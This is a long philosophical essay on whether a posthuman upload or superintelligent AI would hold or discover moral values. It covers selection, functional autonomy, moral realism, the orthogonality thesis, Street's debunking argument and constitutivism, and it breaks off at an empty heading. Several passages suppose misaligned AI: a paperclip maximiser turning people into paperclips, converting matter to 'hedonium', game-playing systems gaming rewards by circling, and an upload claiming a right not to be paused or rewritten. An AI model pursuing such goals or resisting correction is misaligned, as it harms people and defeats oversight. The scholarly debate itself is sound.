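Telling the wolf that wolves need to cooperate does not answer its question. What is true of wolves in general may not be true of this one, just as people cannot tell how many teeth they have from the fact that human beings have thirty-two. Even if this wolf does need the pack, it can still ask how much weight to give that need. McDowell still thought that reason was connected to nature. In his view, upbringing gives people a "second nature" that enables them to recognise reasons, and they can examine those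 reasons only by relying on others they already accept.

Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, replied that practical reason is a characteristic of some life forms, as sight is. Failing to distinguish two colours is a defect in one species and normal in another. Similarly, some creatures could properly use reason only to work out how to satisfy their appetites, and others could properly reason only about their own interests. For human beings, Thompson thought, having made a promise can be a reason to act. A wolf that asks whether to cooperate is therefore still using a power that belongs to its species, and if rational wolves resemble humans in this respect, the idler is reasoning badly.

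This reply removes the suggestion that a reasoning creature has left its nature behind. It also fits Foot's use of human nature as a guide to good reasoning rather than a set of orders. But the wolf still has to find out whether cooperation counts as a reason for its kind, and it cannot learn this by observing wolves that do not reason. Thompson agreed that such knowledge has to come from the inside. He held that treating justice as a reason is part of what makes the human form what it is, and so part of what makes justice a reason for humans. He wrote that their confidence in such reasons must, at some level, be groundless.

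The idea that treating something as a reason helps to make it a reason for one's kind may be tolerable for human beings, because there are many of them. Someone who sees no reason to keep promises can be wrong about the human form, since what is characteristic of people does not depend on that person alone. But the upload is the only member of its kind, so it is hard to see how it could be mistaken. Naturalists could avoid this problem by appealing to standards that hold for every rational agent, whatever its form. As Woodcock argued, they would then be defending a version of Kant's ethics, and the standards would no longer depend on the agent's life form.

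### Selection as a source of values

Evolution might seem to offer a standard that does not depend on identifying a life form. Agents that value their own continuation, or that of their descendants, will tend to outlast agents that do not, so given enough time, most agents will have values of this kind. According to one simple proposal, a posthuman's values should therefore come from this selection process.

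This goes too far even as an explanation. Selection can favour animals that care about food, warmth and their young but never think about persistence. Selection also requires a population whose members differ and pass on their differences. A single upload may have lasted two centuries only because it happened to build its power plant in a good place.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how selection could favour worthless outcomes even while technology advanced. In one scenario, uploaded minds compete by handing more and more of their mental work to specialised modules. The most efficient arrangements might turn out not to be conscious, and competition could then produce a highly advanced society in which nobody is left to benefit. In another, minds remain conscious but spend their lives on monotonous work. Humour, art, play and friendship may have helped human beings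 to reproduce, partly by showing off qualities that are hard to fake. If these activities came to use more resources than they helped agents gain, agents that gave them up could displace the rest.

A defender of selection who says that these futures look worthless only by human standards would still need some other reason to think them good. Predicting that they would last does not show that they are good. McGinn (2020), in *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, makes the point with a smaller example. If intelligent animals had fewer offspring because they took better care of them, less intelligent animals might come to outnumber them. The less intelligent animals would be more successful in the biologist's numerical sense, but their lack of intelligence would not be an improvement.

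Foot does not make this mistake. *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (Hendley, 2009) quotes her distinction between an adaptation, which belongs to the history of a species, and a function, which is the part a feature plays in the lives of its present members. Hendley adds that evolutionary history can still be evidence of a present function. If altruism helped earlier humans live together, it may well do so now. The upload could likewise use its own history as evidence of what its dispositions do for it, but it would still have to decide whether that is worth doing.

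### Functional autonomy

Roden's account of agency, which the disconnection thesis uses, concerns what an individual system can do now. It does not depend on a life form or a history of selection. Roden defined functional autonomy as a system's capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful in turn to other things. Human beings feel a sharp loss of this autonomy as harm. Arthritis, for example, reduces what people can do, while learning a skill or getting fitter extends it.

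Nemura (根村), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, explained how values arise from functions. A function is a process that other processes in the system depend on, and that depends on them in turn. Whatever a function needs is a value for that function. Sunlight is a value for a plant's photosynthesis, although the sun is not part of the plant's system because it does not depend on the plant. This kind of value is objective, because the plant needs light whether or not anyone thinks so. A system can have such values without having any idea of itself.

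When circumstances change, a system may have to break some relations and form others. The upload once relied on the laboratory for electricity and repairs. When the laboratory closed, the upload survived only because it could build its own supply. Drawing on Roden, Nemura concluded that this power to break and form relations is what sustains a self, so agents in a rapidly changing technological world have an interest in being as capable and flexible as they can.

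Nemura called this ethic descriptive and thought people must still choose whether to adopt it. Roden did not regard flexibility as valuable in itself either, but as useful where nobody can control how technology develops. In a more stable world, it might matter less. Nemura nonetheless considered the account an indispensable starting point for posthuman ethics, citing J. L. Mackie's theory that people devised morality to contain conflicts that endangered their lives. On that theory, the will to continue existing has already led to one moral system.

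Human beings, however, needed such a system because they could hurt one another and had to live together. A self-sufficient agent might do better by ending a relationship than by treating the other party fairly. Keeping the upload's promise to preserve its dead friend's letters takes up storage and limits its options, and functional autonomy gives it no reason to keep that promise. A parasite or a tyrant could also be very good at finding new things to exploit. An agent can learn from this account what it needs to continue, but not whether its continuing is worth anything.

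More flexibility may not always help an agent sustain a self. Roden imagined a "hyperplastic" agent that could alter its own structure as finely as it liked without ever losing the ability to do so. Nothing else about it would have to stay the same, so it would not maintain itself in any familiar biological sense. He also argued that, if mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, such an agent could not predict what it would believe or want after a change. The ideas of belief and desire would then be useless to it. An agent that pursued flexibility far enough might therefore lose any stable self to sustain and the ability to ask what it values.

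## Would there be moral truths for it to discover?

On a moral realist view, there may be a true answer to whether it is worth anything for the upload to continue existing, and this answer does not depend on the upload's makers, its kind or its wishes. The upload might discover such truths much as it could discover the mass of a distant star.

For a realist, losing the human standpoint could even be an advantage. People care more about their own children than about strangers, and more about their own species than about others. If these attitudes distort their moral judgement, an agent without them might judge better. Lu argued that an artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of mental tasks, could correct for biases that people rarely notice. One example is the framing effect, in which people judge the same choice differently depending on its wording.

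But removing a bias helps only if what remains is reliable. A compass needle points north once a nearby magnet is removed because the Earth's field still acts on it. Similarly, the realist needs something that would still guide the agent's judgments toward moral truths once the human attitudes are gone.

### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick held that one individual's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He meant that anyone who looks at the world without favouring their own place in it or anyone else's will see no reason to count one person's good for more than an equal good of another's, and he took this to be self-evident. An agent would not need a human body or human affections to see it. But Sidgwick also thought it reasonable for people to put their own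 happiness first, and he never found a way to show that the impartial principle should take priority. An upload that followed him could accept the principle and still have an equally good reason to put its own happiness first.

Derek Parfit argued for a more limited truth in *On What Matters* (2011). His agony argument is directed against subjectivism about reasons, the view that all of an agent's reasons to act come from what it wants, or would want after fully informed deliberation. Parfit imagined a man who knows that some event will put him in agony. Even after such deliberation, the man has no desire to avoid the agony and no other aim that it would frustrate. Subjectivism implies that he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought the man obviously does have a reason, and concluded that subjectivism is false.

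A subjectivist can answer that the man will want the agony to stop once it begins. But if his reasons come from what he wants now, and he does not care now about his future wishes, it is unclear why those wishes should give him a reason. The subjectivist can instead accept the conclusion and say that it seems absurd only because no human being is like him. That answer is less satisfying if posthuman agents are possible, since some of them might be like him.

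Parfit's argument does not depend on human nature, so it would apply to anything that can be in agony. But it concerns only the sufferer's own future. To conclude that the upload should prevent a stranger's agony, a realist has to add something like Sidgwick's principle.

In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams argued that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it. He thought it was as confused to call human beings insignificant to the universe as to say that they matter to it. People who put human beings first can say that human beings matter to them, without claiming that humans have a special cosmic value. Williams denied that this is a prejudice like racism. He imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without human beings, and he asked which side someone was on if they thought humans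 should go along with the aliens.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses a similar conflict that Bostrom described. Suppose only pleasure and suffering matter, and a superintelligence acts on this truth. It would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom suggested setting the Milky Way aside for humans and other animals and converting nearly everything else. A reader persuaded by Williams could oppose the machine out of loyalty to human beings, whereas a strict follower of the impartial principle would have to regret leaving even one galaxy unconverted.

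Realists can keep Sidgwick's claim without his phrase "the point of view of the universe". They can say that agony is bad whether or not the universe has a point of view, just as the Earth orbits the Sun whether or not it has one. Williams's essay is therefore a stronger objection to the idea of cosmic importance than to Parfit's argument. It also offers little to a posthuman agent, because only a human being can defend humans by saying that they are "us". If the upload no longer counts itself as human, the same reasoning would lead it to favour itself, as the only member of its kind.

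### Intelligence and final goals

Even if there are moral truths, an intelligent agent might not act on them. Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. On this view, a highly intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal for its own sake, however pointless or cruel. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

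Taken literally, the thesis is false, as Armstrong observed in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. Armstrong defended a narrower thesis that excludes such goals. He argued that anyone who denies it must hold that there is some goal no efficient agent could have. They must also hold that a society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient agent with that goal, and that no training or evolution could produce one.

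That would be a very strong claim about paperclips. But Armstrong was arguing about which agents are possible, and most agents might still become more moral as they become more intelligent.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at reaching given goals, whereas a superintelligence would surpass humans in virtually every intellectual domain, including ethics. They imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. In the usual story, it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances. They asked why it could not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that it should reflect on its goal.

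Häggström replied that a machine able to consider a claim need not be able to accept it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is also false. Häggström recognised that a realist would reject this definition, because realists do not take "better" to refer to the machine's own goal.

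The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), gave an answer that works even if the realist is right about "better". He accepted that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but thought it might have no motive to change them, because giving up a goal usually counts as a loss when judged by that goal.

According to Dung, Peter Railton proposed in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may depend on each other, citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of generally intelligent systems, and removing it would seriously damage their other abilities. Railton did not claim that an immoral superintelligence was impossible.

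Dung replied that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, yet still care only about paperclips. He found some support in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to maximise a reward their developers specify. Systems can become excellent at maximising very different rewards, including pointless ones. For example, some game-playing systems have circled indefinitely because this collected points.

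Railton could answer that responding appropriately to someone's suffering includes caring about it, so a system would acquire the ability and the motive together. Dung's distinction does not rule this out. He also left open whether developers could teach the full range of a superintelligence's abilities using any reward they liked. If they could not, the abilities would put some limits on the system's goals.

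Examples from human history do not settle the question. Dung recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, and notes that great scientists have held almost every political and ethical outlook. Aaronson's observation is also weaker than it looks, because the Nazis persecuted many of the scientists who opposed them, including Einstein, who did not need exceptional intelligence to see that he should leave.

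### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people expect morality to come with intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one study, 353 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, described as having very high or very low intelligence. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was pursuing.

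Participants thought the more intelligent agents had more moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and more moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The difference in competence was much larger. Leaving aside the study's other factors, intelligence accounted for about half of the variation in competence ratings and 16 per cent of the variation in motivation ratings.

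In another study, 362 people rated an agent, either Tom or a machine, before and after a scientific breakthrough made it vastly more intelligent. Perceived moral motivation rose for both, but about twice as much for the machine as for Tom (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56). In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what such a breakthrough would change. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase moral motivation by similar amounts in the man and the machine. They also expected it to make the machine more trustworthy and more dangerous.

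These experiments are evidence of what people believe, not of whether those beliefs are true. Myers and Everett say that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, a capable system without that training would not match them as closely.

### From moral knowledge to moral action

Dung's answer to Railton relied on a gap between knowing what is right and caring about it. Motivational internalism might close the gap, since it holds that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. The mathematician Olle Häggström examined this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and later named the combination of views it requires the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument has four steps:

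1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which claims these are (moral truth is knowable).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will act accordingly (a strong form of internalism).
4. Therefore, a superintelligence that learns the moral truth will act morally.

Häggström was sceptical that all three premises are true. The third is much stronger than ordinary internalism, on which moral judgements guarantee only some motivation. A machine with a faint wish to spare people and an overwhelming wish for paperclips would satisfy the ordinary version even as it killed everyone. Dung adds that many internalists accept only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so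 its moral judgements might not motivate it.

The premises have considerable support among specialists. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88 per cent anti-realism and 11.40 per cent some other view. On motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80 per cent externalism and 16.74 per cent some other view. Far fewer may accept both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, and on these figures the overlap could be as small as about 7 per cent.

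Dung granted, for the sake of argument, that everyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, but argued that this claim concerns what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how anyone will behave. Internalists, who hold this view, say that an amoralist, even one who teaches ethics, either does not fully mean the word "ought" or lacks the concept. They would likewise say that a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarked "is not comforting".

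Häggström's argument remains valid, but Dung's reply makes its second premise much harder to accept. If nobody can make a moral judgement without the right motivation, intelligence alone may not be enough for moral knowledge. A machine without that motivation could learn everything moral philosophers have written and never know, in the internalist's sense, that killing is wrong.

A realist could claim instead that understanding why agony is bad would cause an agent to care about it, even if the agent hadn't before. This is a bolder claim than internalism because it is about what understanding causes. A more cautious realist could accept the orthogonality thesis and say that the paperclip maximiser is skilled but irrational, like Parfit's man who does not care about his future agony. There would then be moral truths about what the machine has reason to do, even if it never did it.

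### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) raised another difficulty for the claim that moral truth is knowable. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, she argued that realists cannot explain how evolution could have led people to independent truths about value. She began with how natural selection shaped what people care about. A creature that saw an act's danger to its life as a reason to do it would not have survived long, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants.

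Street thought this influence was indirect, because people do not inherit considered moral judgements genetically. Selection shaped more basic tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and such tendencies later influenced what reflective creatures judged to be right. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill children who were not their own, and their considered morality would probably reflect this.

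The realist has to say whether selection had anything to do with moral truth. If it did not, people's values could match the moral truth only by luck, and most moral beliefs are probably false. Realists may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agreed that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people can only test some of their value judgements against others, so if selection distorted all of them, people are using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements.

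If selection did have something to do with moral truth, the realist must hold that it favoured ancestors who could recognise such truths. Street called this the tracking account and compared it with a rival, the adaptive link account. According to the rival, judging that they should care for their children made people care for them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Street thought this explanation was better in three ways:

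- *Simplicity.* It does not need independent moral truths as well as the judgements.
- *Clarity.* It is obvious why an animal benefits from noticing a predator or a fire, but no animal can fall over a moral truth or be its prey.
- *Explanatory power.* It accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account cannot explain these by saying that they are true.

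*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defended the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. A successful defence would have to show that true moral beliefs were useful to our ancestors partly because they were true.

Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what makes creatures flourish. Animals can detect many natural facts, so this view seems to explain how evolved creatures could know moral ones. Street replied that someone still has to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and people do so using the same judgements that selection shaped. Lu adds that some naturalists explain moral knowledge by appealing to evolved human feelings, and a machine without such feelings would need another way to learn the same facts.

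### The comparison with mathematics

Realists often reply that an argument like Street's would also undermine mathematics. Understanding prime numbers did not help our ancestors have more children, and prime numbers do not cause anything, yet people know a great deal about them. Moral knowledge might similarly be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. If people could develop number theory from counting animals, they could perhaps develop impartial concern for everyone from caring about a few companions.

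Street considered a version of this reply that uses astrophysics. She accepted that selection never favoured astrophysicists, but thought astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities to learn about the physical world, which were useful because they gave true results. The realist needs a similar starting point for morality. If the simpler ability had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence that it developed into an ability to find it. If it did detect moral truths, the realist is relying on the tracking account again.

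Counting provides a starting point of this kind for mathematics. If the upload has twelve spare pumps, uses five and believes that it has eight left, it will eventually run out unexpectedly, and part of the explanation is that only seven were left. But if it wrongly believes that it may break promises to the dead, it may never run into trouble as a result. Mathematicians can also look for a proof, or derive a contradiction from a false assumption, but an agent that values paperclips above everything else may never contradict itself. Parfit could still call it irrational, but Street's argument challenges our confidence in that sort of judgement.

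The comparison does show that people can know about things that do not cause anything. A related reply to Street, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common, is that her argument would equally show that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes, which seems absurd. Street was willing to extend her argument in this way, but then the reasons for believing in evolution, on which her argument relies, would depend on people's attitudes too.

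Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argued that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already have. He considered what follows if a normative claim is true, and what follows if it is false. One such claim is that pain is usually bad for whoever feels it. If it is true, selection led creatures towards a true belief by making them dislike pain, even though the belief's truth played no part in the process. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and the realist should accept the sceptical result.

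This argument may reassure someone who is already confident that pain is bad, but it is less helpful to an agent that wants to know whether its confidence is justified. A paperclip maximiser could use the same argument to conclude that, if paperclips are good, its training has luckily led it to the truth.

### Is the badness of pain an exception?

Realists often treat pain as their best example, and Parfit's argument depends on it. Street answered with a second dilemma, about what pain is. Suppose a sensation can be a pain even if the creature feeling it does not mind it. Then a patient could take a drug that makes him enjoy the pain from his broken leg. He would still have reasons to let the leg heal, but it is implausible that the pain itself would give him a reason to stop it.

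Suppose instead that a sensation is a pain only if the creature is inclined to treat it as something to avoid or stop. Street argued that pain is then bad partly because of the creature's own attitude, so its badness does not show that value is independent of all attitudes.

Parfit could accept much of this. He held that pain is bad because people dislike the sensation while they are having it, and he did not count this dislike as a judgement about reasons. He denied that someone must have a present desire to avoid future agony in order to have a reason to avoid it. Street defines realism so that moral truths cannot depend on any attitude, including an animal's immediate dislike of a sensation. A realist can use a weaker definition, which requires only that moral truths be independent of what anyone believes or judges.

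Under this weaker realism, a posthuman agent would still have something to discover. If the upload no longer minds any sensation, none of its own sensations is bad for it in this way, but it could still learn that other creatures mind theirs. The agony argument does not establish whether their dislike gives the upload a reason to help.

### Values shaped by training or design

Street thought the same dilemma could arise from any cause of people's values, not only natural selection, if it met two conditions. The cause must influence their values so much that scepticism would follow if it were distorting, and its influence must have a better explanation than that it tracked the truth. Training could easily meet both. It might determine nearly everything a machine values, and its developers could explain the result by the behaviour they rewarded, without mentioning moral truth.

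However, developers, unlike natural selection, can try to give a machine true values. If they know some moral truths and pass them on, the machine's values are related to the truth. But the same problem then arises for the developers, whose own moral judgements are products of evolution and culture. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that a machine could inherit its makers' errors if they failed to deal properly with arguments like Street's.

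Perhaps a machine could at least discard the values that evolution explains best. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Their argument would favour Sidgwick's principle, which a posthuman agent with no relatives or rivals might find easy to adopt.

The argument casts doubt on egoism without giving much positive support to impartial benevolence. Street noted that evolution also gives people no tendency to treat the colour purple as a reason to scream, and this does not suggest that purple is such a reason. The argument may also not apply to machines. If developers trained a machine to be impartially benevolent, training would explain that value just as selection explains self-interest in humans. The machine would then have the same reason to doubt its benevolence that people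 have to doubt their egoism.

A machine that took such arguments seriously might also go too far. In a case Dale and Saad consider, a machine accepts that people's preference for their own species comes from tribalism, and might then abandon everything else with a tribal origin, including a justified concern for friends and family. Hiding these arguments from the machine would also be risky, because if it noticed the omission, it could infer that its makers expected it to give up its values if it saw them.

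Agreement between agents with different histories would be better evidence of moral truth than one agent's confidence. Häggström, using a suggestion of Armstrong's, described an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, these paths could end almost anywhere, whereas the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that they all end at the same point. The paths might also have a moderate number of possible endpoints, or some might never settle.

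If the upload, an alien species and a machine that had learned nothing from humans all came to accept Sidgwick's principle, the explanation might be that the principle is true and all three had discovered it. They might also have accepted it because they had all needed to cooperate with others. Agreement among machines that had learned from human writing would be weaker evidence of a moral truth, because they could all have taken the principle from writers who had read Sidgwick.

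## Does being an agent commit it to any values?

Agents with different histories might also agree on a principle because nothing can act without accepting it. Constitutivists hold that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. If they are right, these norms would bind the upload even if it neither inherited them nor found them in the world, and would still bind it after it left human society.

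Constitutivists often compare acting to playing chess. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains that someone who is not trying to checkmate her opponent is not playing chess, even if she moves the pieces. For anyone who does play, the correct move is the one most likely to lead to checkmate. A player cannot reject this standard by saying she doesn't care about checkmate, because then she isn't playing. Constitutivists look for an aim or principle that is essential to acting, as the aim of checkmate is essential to playing chess.

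### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), began with the ability to reflect. She thought that other animals simply act on their desires, whereas a reflective agent can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent can act on a desire only if it takes the desire to be a reason.
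2. To decide whether a desire is a reason, the agent needs a practical identity, which is a description under which it values itself, such as "mother" or "citizen".
3. It could give up any particular identity of this kind. But it cannot do without one altogether, because it would then have no reasons and could not act.
4. It needs a practical identity because it is a reflective agent. If it treats any identity as a source of reasons, it must therefore value itself as a reflective agent.
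5. It must also value rational nature in anyone else who has it.

Korsgaard called what the agent values its "humanity", a term she took from Kant, who, she explains in *Fellow Creatures*, identified humanity with rational nature. Her argument would therefore apply to the upload, or to any machine that could reflect on its desires, as much as to a biological human being. She expected even alien scientists to share people's most general concepts of the right and the good, because anyone who investigates the world has already asked what they ought to believe. She also inferred that such scientists would be social beings, which the upload no longer is.

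The upload could stop thinking of itself as the dead woman's friend, and it would then have less reason to keep its promise to preserve her letters. It could not give up its need for reasons in the same way, because asking whether it should would already involve looking for a reason.

The argument shows at most that the upload must regard itself as valuable. Korsgaard thought this was enough, because she held that value is visible only from the standpoint of someone making a choice. A realist would still want to know whether the upload really is valuable.

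In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) doubted that reflection has to go all the way back to rational nature. He imagined a loving son who knows that a different upbringing would have made him a different person. Someone urges him to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time visiting his sick mother. The son can admit that his identity is an accident and still see no reason to question it, since the advantages of the trader's life would persuade only someone who had already stopped being a loving son.

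Stern preferred another version of the argument. He suggested that people value their particular identities because these give them reasons to live by, and that nobody can think it important to live by reasons without valuing themselves as a rational agent. He thought this version succeeds if one accepts Korsgaard's rejection of realism. But if relieving pain is worthwhile in itself, as a realist might say, an agent could have a reason to relieve pain even if it thought itself worthless.

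Stern also warned that Satan could use a simpler version of the argument to conclude that he must value his own devilish nature, because it makes his choices seem good to him. Valuing oneself specifically as a rational agent seems to avoid this result, since Satan shares rational agency with everyone else who acts for reasons.

Korsgaard later revised step 4. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she held that valuing people means treating the objects of their interests or choices as valuable, so agents who treat their own choices in this way already value themselves. She no longer relied on the general thesis that whatever makes other things valuable must be valuable itself. The revision makes step 4 easier to accept but weakens its conclusion. A paperclip maximiser that thought its project worthwhile would value itself in this sense, but would still seem free to regard everyone else's projects as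 worthless.

### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from what agents need. He argued that any agent would contradict itself if it rejected the following reasoning:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to act for it.
3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
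4. I must therefore claim a right to them. Otherwise I would have to accept that others may take away what I cannot do without.
5. My ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes. If I named something narrower, such as my intelligence, I would have to accept that I would have no right without it, although I would need freedom just as much.
6. Every agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must accept that they all have these rights.

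The upload's well-being would include electricity, working hardware and an intact memory, and its freedom would include not having others pause or rewrite it. If Gewirth was right, it could not claim these things for itself and deny their equivalents to human beings. However, the argument covers agents, not everything that can suffer. Gewirth gave rights to creatures that fall short of full agency only in proportion to how closely they approach it.

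### From my agency to yours

An agent may have to value its own agency without having to value anyone else's. Bernard Williams made this objection to Gewirth in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent needs its freedom and does not want others to interfere, but it need not think they *ought* not to. It might just intend to stop them. Similarly, a chess player needs to protect her king and knows her opponent needs to protect his, but she does not think she should help him.

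Korsgaard accepted part of this objection. Consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are for me, but it cannot require me to share your reasons. She added that even if an argument from consistency worked, it would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, whereas morality requires that I owe it to you.

Korsgaard therefore tried to show that reasons cannot be private. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could, in principle, understand. If a word meant only whatever made me feel like saying it, I could never use it wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thought that reasons also require the possibility of error, and concluded that people must be able to share them too.

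Korsgaard found support for this in ordinary conversation. If you call my name in the street, I can walk on, but I will be ignoring you, and I will probably feel that I owe you an excuse. Suppose I am tormenting a stranger who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" I realise that I would resent it and think my tormentor obliged to stop. The stranger's objection must oblige me in the same way, unless I refuse to see myself as one person among others. She thought I could not refuse, because to understand the stranger's words is already to recognise that each of us is someone.

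Stern says that critics have dismissed this part of the argument more brusquely than any other. He quotes John Skorupski's reply that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Other people can understand that the egoist's gain gives him a reason to act, and even agree that he is rational to pursue it, without having any reason to help him.

Skorupski's reply seems right, and it is especially damaging in the case of posthumans. Many people find it hard to ignore a voice calling their name, but an upload that had altered its social feelings might not. It could understand every word, accept that the speaker was someone, and still treat the request only as information about what the speaker wanted. In Street's Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons depend on what it already values, so she would not expect agency alone to give the upload a reason to comply.

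### The shmagency objection

In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), David Enoch argued that constitutivism would fail even if every step of these arguments worked. In her later work, Korsgaard held that action aims at self-constitution, or making oneself into a unified agent. Enoch imagined someone who grants this but replies that they don't care about being an agent. They are happy to be a "shmagent" and perform "shmactions", which are much like agents and actions but lack the aim of self-constitution.

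Enoch supported his objection with the chess comparison. If the building is about to collapse, a player should leave, even if moving her rook is the best move on the board. The norms of chess give her a reason to move the rook only if she has a reason to play. Enoch argued that the norms of agency likewise give someone a reason only if they have a reason to be an agent. Constitutivists cannot get this reason from the norms of agency, because the shmagent questions the authority of those norms. At best, constitutivists can say that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to follow the norms. Enoch allowed that people may have a reason to be agents, but he thought it would have to come from somewhere else.

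Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, all other activities fall under it, since starting a game, finishing it and deciding whether to play another are all things an agent does. Second, agents cannot set their agency aside while they ask whether they should be agents, because asking for reasons already exercises agency. The philosopher J. David Velleman similarly argued that someone without the aim of agency is not engaged in practical reasoning and so cannot demand a reason to act. A shmagent that argued with a constitutivist would therefore be an agent, and one that merely recited Enoch's objection without reasoning would pose no threat to constitutivism.

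Enoch had also suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, as someone playing chess at gunpoint might make legal moves without trying to win. Ferrero answered that people who pretend to play chess are still acting for reasons of their own, and that nobody can pretend to be an agent in general, because only agents can pretend.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch argued that a problem can remain even if nobody can state it consistently. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the intellect. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to consider whether she is right. Enoch also denied that being unable to stop caring about something is a reason to care about it. He called himself a grudging patriot, who cannot help being moved by the national anthem or a local team's success but thinks he should not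 care about them.

Enoch is right that inescapability does not supply authority. Ferrero did not claim that inescapability proves agency worthwhile, and he left agents free to ask whether it is. Silverstein thought constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. He defended constitutivism differently, by distinguishing two people who might ask Enoch's question.

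An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain an agent. People face versions of this question when they consider a general anaesthetic or throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Silverstein argued that the norms of agency can settle the question even if the answer is "no". If all action aims at pleasure, for example, that aim might give people a reason to stop deliberating, because they sometimes get more pleasure when they aren't trying to. The aim would still keep its authority, just as a country's laws keep theirs when they allow people to emigrate.

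The other is a shmagent that wonders whether to become an agent. Silverstein argued that it can have no reason to, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons. Inventing the word "shmaction" does not create reasons for shmaction, just as inventing the word "raction" for what rocks do would not give rocks reasons. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

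This reply is better, but it requires constitutivists to make a substantial claim about what reasons are, namely that being a reason for action *just is* being suitably related to the aim of agency. Silverstein notes that Enoch recognised that such an explanation was possible, and the shmagency objection would not refute it. But a realist like Parfit would reject it, since he held that the reason to avoid future agony does not depend on anyone's aims.

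### Redesigning one's own agency

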